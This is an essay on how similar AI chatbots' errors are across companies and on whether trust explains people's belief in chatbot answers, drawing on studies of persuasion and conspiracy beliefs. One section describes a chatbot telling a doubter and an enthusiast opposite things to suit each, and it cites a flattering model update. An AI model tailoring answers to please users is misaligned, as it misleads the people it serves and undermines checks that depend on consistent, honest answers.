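Suppose 1,000 people need advice on one question, and any adviser has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If each person has a separate, independent adviser, about 50 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will get a wrong answer and a 95% chance that none will.

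If 1,000 people ask the same question and each has a 5% risk of getting a wrong answer, an average of 50 will get one, whether they all ask one model or each ask an independent adviser. Someone who only ever asks one source has no reason to care which arrangement he lives under. The arrangement matters when people compare answers. If two neighbours with independent advisers get the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 99.7% of the time. If they both asked the one model, it is right 95% of the time, and they learn nothing from agreeing. With independent advisers, the 50 or so people who got a wrong answer might also be corrected by the 950 or so who got the right one.

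This hardly matters for the capsules, since the worst outcome is 1,000 wasted purchases. It matters much more if the wrong answer is about the safe dose of a common painkiller, because a hospital that can treat 50 poisoned patients may not be able to treat 1,000.

Researchers call the widespread use of one system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judges would. People choosing a chatbot could face the same problem. Each person is best off asking the most accurate one, but if everyone does, nobody nearby can offer a second opinion.

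Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they do not give everyone exactly the same answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes forecasts by ten copies of the same model. Their errors still had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### How far different companies' models err alike

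A person could check a chatbot's answer by putting the same question to chatbots from other companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best chatbots, which people are most likely to consult, were therefore less useful as checks on each other than weaker ones.

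More recent models follow the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one.

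Adding weaker models made the group much more independent but only slightly more accurate. When five small open models joined six leading ones, the group went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time instead of 90%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the others.

Polling models also brought little benefit in tests on Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a layperson might not know which model was best or which one to believe when they disagreed.

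Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can be a better guide than software trained to check each step of a solution. But it fails when every model has learnt the same habit. On one physics problem, four models made the same assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions, when the correct answer was 3,536. Some apparent errors may instead be flaws in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question on which every model chose D and the official answer was B.

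### Whether the models are really too alike

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what such measurements prove. Two students who get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will often agree without copying. Jo and colleagues analysed data from the same two sources as Kim and colleagues but adjusted for each question's difficulty. In the smaller set, of 72 models, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

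But the correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their design and training data, they found almost no excess agreement. If every model in a group has the same blind spot, the results look the same as if the questions were hard. In the larger set, some similarity remained after the correction. Models clustered by developer or family, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

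In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on tests ranging from school mathematics to graduate science. Pairs of models shared wrong answers more often than chance, even after adjusting for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. The excess was modest, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

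Someone deciding how much weight to give three matching chatbot answers doesn't need to know why chatbots share errors. Even if they share them because the questions are hard, their agreement is still weak evidence on hard questions. The cause does matter when comparing chatbots with scientists, who also share errors on hard questions. To find out whether chatbots share more errors than scientists do, researchers would have to put the same questions to a panel of scientists and count the errors they share. The experiments described here did not do that.

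Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rough comparison between AI models and human forecasters. On 568 questions about real events, errors by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which Spiro takes from earlier research. At those rates, eleven people would be worth between 2.8 and 5.5 independent forecasters, and eleven models about 1.3. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because part of the 0.77 may reflect how hard the events were to predict. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so two forecasters who independently answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

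Chatbots could also make human advisers more alike. If the nutrition scientist had asked a chatbot about the capsules before she answered, her agreement with it would be weaker evidence for the man that it was right. Spiro looked for this effect among forecasters on the website Metaculus and found no clear sign that their predictions had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

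### How similar the open-ended answers are

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a list of options. If someone asks how to keep their memory sharp, the chatbot selects which methods to mention. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to how similar different models' answers to such requests are. In its best-known example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), other studies have found that LLMs' output is less varied than human writing or web search results.

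Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. The average difference in meaning between any two models' answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the same and 1 roughly means unrelated. They call this a narrow band of high similarity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the earlier evidence. They labelled what each metaphor compared time to and did not find two clusters. They also object that the original research compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to the same question will be more alike whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

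Similar answers are fine if they are good. Ten nutrition scientists would probably all recommend exercise and sleep. The danger is that if every chatbot leaves out the same options, someone who has asked three of them may think they have heard them all.

### Private answers that nobody else can contest

A model can also cause the opposite problem by giving different people different answers. Suppose the man and his brother both talk to the same chatbot about the capsules, and neither sees the other's conversation. The man says he doubts the capsules, and the chatbot tells him that the trials were weak. His brother says they have changed his life, and the chatbot tells him that some people do benefit.

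Scientific agreement depends on public statements. A nutrition researcher who thinks a supplement works has to publish her evidence, and a rival can quote her, reanalyse her data and write a reply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, names its authors and invites outside experts to comment on its drafts. A critic of a chatbot's view of the supplement can quote only the answer he was given, and the next person may get a different one.

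Marchal and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI systems remember more about their users. They warn that a system that tailors information to what it predicts a person needs or wants to read could trap them in an "epistemic silo", where they never meet an unfamiliar point of view. They also worry about false consensus, in which AI systems fill the internet with material that seems to come from many independent sources. If the man searched the web to check the chatbot's answer, he might then find pages that the same model had written.

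This kind of variety does not make up for the lack of independent advisers, because the answers vary with users' opinions rather than with separate evidence. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people already believe in the capsules, and the chatbot wrongly agrees with a quarter of them and answers everyone else correctly. It misleads 50 people, the same number as the independent advisers would on average. But all 50 already believed in the capsules, and they are probably the least willing to listen to a neighbour who got a different answer.

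Outsiders can partly get around the privacy of chatbot conversations by posing as different kinds of user. A tester could ask about the capsules 100 times as a doubter and 100 times as an enthusiast, then publish how the answers differed. That would be a public claim about how the chatbot answers people in private, which its maker could dispute.

### How blame spreads after a failure

When an AI system makes a serious mistake, people tend to hold it against other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Most of the experiments concerned AI in government, such as systems that allocate benefits or detect fraud. Participants who learned that an algorithm had failed were more likely to expect another algorithm to fail than participants who learned that a person had failed were to expect another person to fail. The person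 was typically a government employee, so the experiments do not show how far one scientist's mistake damages trust in other scientists.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to how people sort others into groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated human workers 5.34 for belonging to the same group as themselves and algorithms 1.86. People generally see less variety in other groups than in their own, so algorithms look interchangeable to them. The researchers add that this perception may be inaccurate, because different contractors and agencies build the government's systems, which are unlikely to be similar.

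That criticism of people's reasoning was fair for benefits software but is less fair for chatbots, whose errors overlap even when rival companies built them. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 5% of questions, and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. If the first is wrong about the capsules, the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 5% to about 58%. For two human advisers with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.2, it would rise to 24%. Someone who heard that one chatbot got the question wrong would be sensible to doubt the others' answers to it. Two products with different names may even run on the same model, in which case a failure in one is nearly direct evidence about the other.

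People go wrong when they distrust an AI system on one kind of question because it made a mistake on another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract in which researchers report that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. A person who fails at something easy probably can't do much else, so people infer too much from an AI system's failures at easy tasks and its successes at hard ones. A patient who saw a chatbot miscount the letters in a word might dismiss its sound advice about his blood thinner. If he saw it solve a difficult equation, he might accept bad advice.

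If customers, fairly or not, blame the whole industry for one AI company's failures, that company bears only part of the damage and gains less from being more careful than its rivals. Longoni and colleagues found that failures of AI in government also made people less inclined to apply for public benefits and services.

### What uniformity makes possible

Because one model answers everyone, people can examine it more thoroughly than any profession. To find out how 1,000 pharmacists answer questions about supplements and blood thinners, a regulator would have to test each of them. With a chatbot, it can test the system everyone will use before anyone relies on it. If the model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions of this kind without a mistake, the regulator can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below one in 1,000. That result would apply only until the model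 is next updated.

A developer can also correct the model for all its users at once. Doctors sometimes keep recommending a treatment for years after trials have discredited it, because each doctor has to learn of the results and accept them. If a chatbot wrongly says that the capsules are safe with blood thinners, a single change can fix the answer for everyone who asks afterward. But an update can also introduce an error for everyone, as OpenAI's flattering update did in April 2025. A company can limit the damage by releasing each new version to a small share of users first. If it gave an update to 1% of the 1,000 people, about ten would get the new wrong answer, and the other 990 would still get the old model's answer, which could be compared with the new one.

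## Whether trust explains who believes AI

Research on scientists usually treats trust as the reason people accept or reject what scientists say about topics such as vaccines and the climate. If trust works the same way for AI, the people who trust a chatbot most should be the easiest for it to convince, and anything that damages their trust should make its answers less convincing. Surveys can show who trusts chatbots, but only experiments can show whether trust makes people believe them.

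### Who trusts chatbots

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources, with each person answering for two of six topics. Chatbots ranked below experts and online search on every topic, and below friends and family on every topic except climate change. They ranked above newspapers and television, and well above social media.

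| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much | Odds ratio for weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% | 3.39 |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% | 4.17 |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% | 4.54 |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% | 3.64 |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% | 3.27 |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% | 3.52 |

The last column compares people who used a chatbot at least once a week with everyone else. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the less frequent users trusted chatbots on health, their odds would be 1 to 1. Weekly users' odds would then be 3.64 to 1, so about 78% of them would trust chatbots on health. That is a large gap, but it doesn't make weekly users 3.64 times as likely to trust chatbots.

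No demographic difference was nearly as large. Each extra decade of age was associated with 12% to 14% higher odds of trusting chatbots on elections, law and health. Right-leaning people trusted them slightly more on elections, law and relationships. Men had 49% higher odds than other respondents of trusting them on public services, but gender made no clear difference on other topics, and having a degree made no clear difference on any topic.

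People may trust chatbots because they have used them and liked the answers, or use them because they already trusted them. Enthusiasm for new technology could also lead to both trust and use. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results for older people hint that use does not fully explain trust. Among weekly users, older people were less likely than younger people to use chatbots for any of the five purposes the survey covered, yet on three topics older respondents trusted chatbots more when the analysis controlled for weekly use.

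The percentages are probably too high. The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members volunteer for studies, and 93% of them had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. If LLM users are more trusting than non-users, the panel overstates trust. The question was also about accuracy, so someone who only relies on a chatbot, as he relies on his bathroom scales, could say that he trusts it very much.

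### Whether doubts about scientists extend to AI

American surveys have generally found less trust in scientists among conservatives, strongly religious people and people with little formal education. If trust in AI came from the same attitudes, these groups should also trust chatbots less.

The evidence on politics is mixed. Liberals and conservatives differ much less over AI scientists than over scientists in general, and in the UK survey the right was slightly more trusting of chatbots. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a 2021 study that linked conservatism to distrust of AI. But in the paper's own survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024, neither Republicans nor Democrats differed clearly from other people in how much AI worried them or whether they supported its development. More religious people worried slightly more but did not support AI less,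 and better-educated people supported it more.

Palm and colleagues also found that people who trusted science worried less about AI and supported it more. They measured trust in science with a single question about whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. The most optimistic people scored about 1.3 points higher than the most pessimistic on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI, other things being equal. But this question measures faith in progress more than trust in scientists. The man with the memory capsules could think nutrition scientists are entirely honest and still believe that most inventions cause new problems. Supporting AI development is also different from believing what a chatbot says about capsules.

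Distrust of human experts can even go together with confidence in a machine. In the experiment with the nurses, people sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment comparing trust in AI advances with trust in other scientific advances. In spring 2024, 1,491 US adults read three short news items, one each on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science, and all rated how much they trusted each advance. Trust in the AI advance was lower in every field, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

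These gaps reflect more than the difference between AI and science, because the two groups read about different kinds of things. On dating, one group read about companion chatbots such as Replika, and the other about the role of oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love, so one was judging a product and the other a research finding. The medical items were more alike, since one described a program that detects cervical cancer in images and the other an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. The gap was smallest in medicine, and nearly all of it came from women, who trusted the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other one. Men trusted the two about equally.

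Four ratings statistically accounted for about 90% of the medical gap: how well people understood the advance, how much good they expected from it, and how afraid and how excited it made them. So people seem to have been reporting their hopes and fears about an invention. The experiment didn't ask whether they would accept a diagnosis from it. The difference between feelings about AI and trust in its answers may also explain why older Americans were warier of AI than younger ones when they read about language and dating, while older people in Britain were more inclined to trust chatbots' information on several topics.

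### Changing the source while keeping the argument

Experiments on persuasion measure belief directly, before and after a conversation. The best known is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they were too shallow and general. Believers often have a lot of information about their theory, much of it wrong, and can overwhelm a doubter with evidence. An LLM can respond to each person's specific evidence.

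In the experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4 Turbo about it. Their belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and Nieman Lab quotes the researchers as saying that the effect lasted for at least two months without weakening. The effect was smaller when the theory was central to a person's worldview, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. In a fact-checked sample, 99% of the model's arguments were true, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. In *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up with 1,297 people, the same researchers tested eight versions of the conversation, and the effect held up in most of them.

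Those results leave open whether people changed their minds because the arguments were good or because a machine made them. A machine might seem politically neutral, and admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing than admitting one to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that the same chatbot was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a detectable difference. Of the people told they had an expert, 45% wrote comments showing they took it for a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result.

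Boissin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence persuade people regardless of what they think of the source. But their experiment shows only that labelling the source as an AI or an expert made no difference, and people may have trusted the two equally. Arguments from facts also depend on some trust in whoever supplies them, and participants had to accept most of the facts on somebody's word. If a chatbot tells a man who thinks explosives brought down the Twin Towers that fire weakens steel long before it melts, he can believe it or look it up, but he probably can't test it.

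The label did matter in a later experiment on health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot presented as either an AI or a person. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and it made no difference which. None of them would have had medical qualifications, so the human label seems to have helped without any.

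People rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in persuasion. But they gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had been persuaded may have rated their partner as more neutral for that reason. Ballot and colleagues also dropped 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, roughly a third of those told their partner was human. The doubters resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief. But people who believe what a researcher says about their partner may also believe more of what the partner says, so dropping the doubters could by itself widen the gap.

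Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake, and that the public may have grown warier since the earlier experiment. Either would explain why the label mattered in one study and not the other. Neither experiment involved a real human persuader or was designed to make anyone distrust the chatbot.

### What happens when trust falls

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, came closer to manipulating trust itself. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to correct it. Some participants first read a warning that the model had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph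 of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who started with firm beliefs, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, and 22% did so after the strongest one. People who read that warning still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

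The warning removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect but left most of it intact, which could mean that trust explains only a minor part of why people believe chatbots. But the warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a scandal that destroyed trust might reduce the effect much more. Or the warning may have worked mainly by stirring party loyalty, in which case researchers can learn little about trust in general from the result. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a different warning, against misinformation written by AI, also changed stated trust only slightly, accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. Researchers would need to lower trust much further to learn how much people believe AI they don't trust.

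### More facts, true or not

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human trying to change their minds. In three, the subject was a UK policy question, and people rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. Members of the public were the least persuasive, 8.2 points behind AI, and professional canvassers were 5.9 points behind. AI's toughest opponents were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

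| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average seconds to reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |

When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of such claims very closely predicted how persuasive each group was, whether human or AI. After accounting for this number, the researchers could not detect any further advantage in being an AI.

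The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If they believed their partner because they thought it was honest, they were very poor judges of its honesty.

All this seems to favour argument over source, but the number of claims may affect what people think of the source. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why more claims persuade, and one explanation they offer is that people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who hears 37 facts in a quarter of an hour may also conclude that the speaker knows the subject. That would be trust in the speaker's competence, formed on poor grounds during the conversation, so a survey about trust in chatbots answered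 beforehand would not measure it.

### A general attitude and a particular answer

A standing objection to using any surveys in this debate is that they measure a general attitude, whereas belief depends on the particular answer. The man may tell a pollster that he trusts chatbots "somewhat" on health and then reject what his chatbot says about the capsules.

A man can trust a chatbot and still reject its answer without contradicting himself. Suppose he thinks it gets 80% of yes-or-no health questions right, and his brother has made him 90% sure that some capsules work. If the chatbot then says they don't, he should still be about 69% sure that they do. His niece trusts the chatbot equally but has no opinion about the capsules, so the same answer should make her 80% sure that they don't work. The man would have to trust the chatbot more for its answer to change his mind. If he thought it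 was right 95% of the time, he should become only about 32% sure that the capsules work.

So the same trust can go with opposite beliefs. The experiment with the nurses fits this, since surprising advice scored lower whichever adviser gave it. The surveys still have some use, though, because people have no firm opinion on most of the questions they ask a chatbot, and general trust should matter a good deal there. Trust should therefore predict how much a person believes of what a chatbot tells him over a year much better than it predicts his reaction to one answer.

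None of these studies tested that prediction by measuring how much people trusted a chatbot and then recording which of many answers they believed. DiGiuseppe and Robison did ask about trust in AI beforehand and found no sign that it changed the effect of the warning, but that doesn't establish whether more trusting people changed their minds more.

### Trust without influence

With scientists too, trust doesn't always lead to belief. In 2025 two researchers who run international surveys argued that science has lost influence but not trust. In a survey of 28 countries in late 2023, 74% of people trusted scientists to tell them the truth about new technology, which agrees with the favourable ratings in the 68-country survey. But 78% trusted friends and family on the same subject, and 74% trusted "someone like me". The two researchers think the problem is misplaced trust in sources that don't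 know the answer, which leaves scientists competing with those sources.

On this account trust still matters, but how much someone trusts scientists does little to predict whom they will believe when their friends and scientists disagree. Its own figures show some connection between trust and behaviour. Among people confident in their own judgement about health, only 54% of those with higher trust in the health system had received every recommended COVID-19 vaccination, though that was more than the 40% among those with lower trust.

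People trust chatbots less than experts but may consult them more readily, because a chatbot answers at once and most people can't call a nutrition scientist. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source that is always available and trusted enough over one they trust more but can't easily reach. Their survey did not ask why people consulted one source and not another, so this remains a plausible guess.

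If the guess is right, how often people talk to a chatbot could matter more than how much they trust it. The effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In their experiment on giving, AI persuaded people to donate far more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were paid, and most conversations were between strangers and lasted 10 to 14 minutes. None of these experiments followed people who, like the man, talk to a chatbot most evenings.
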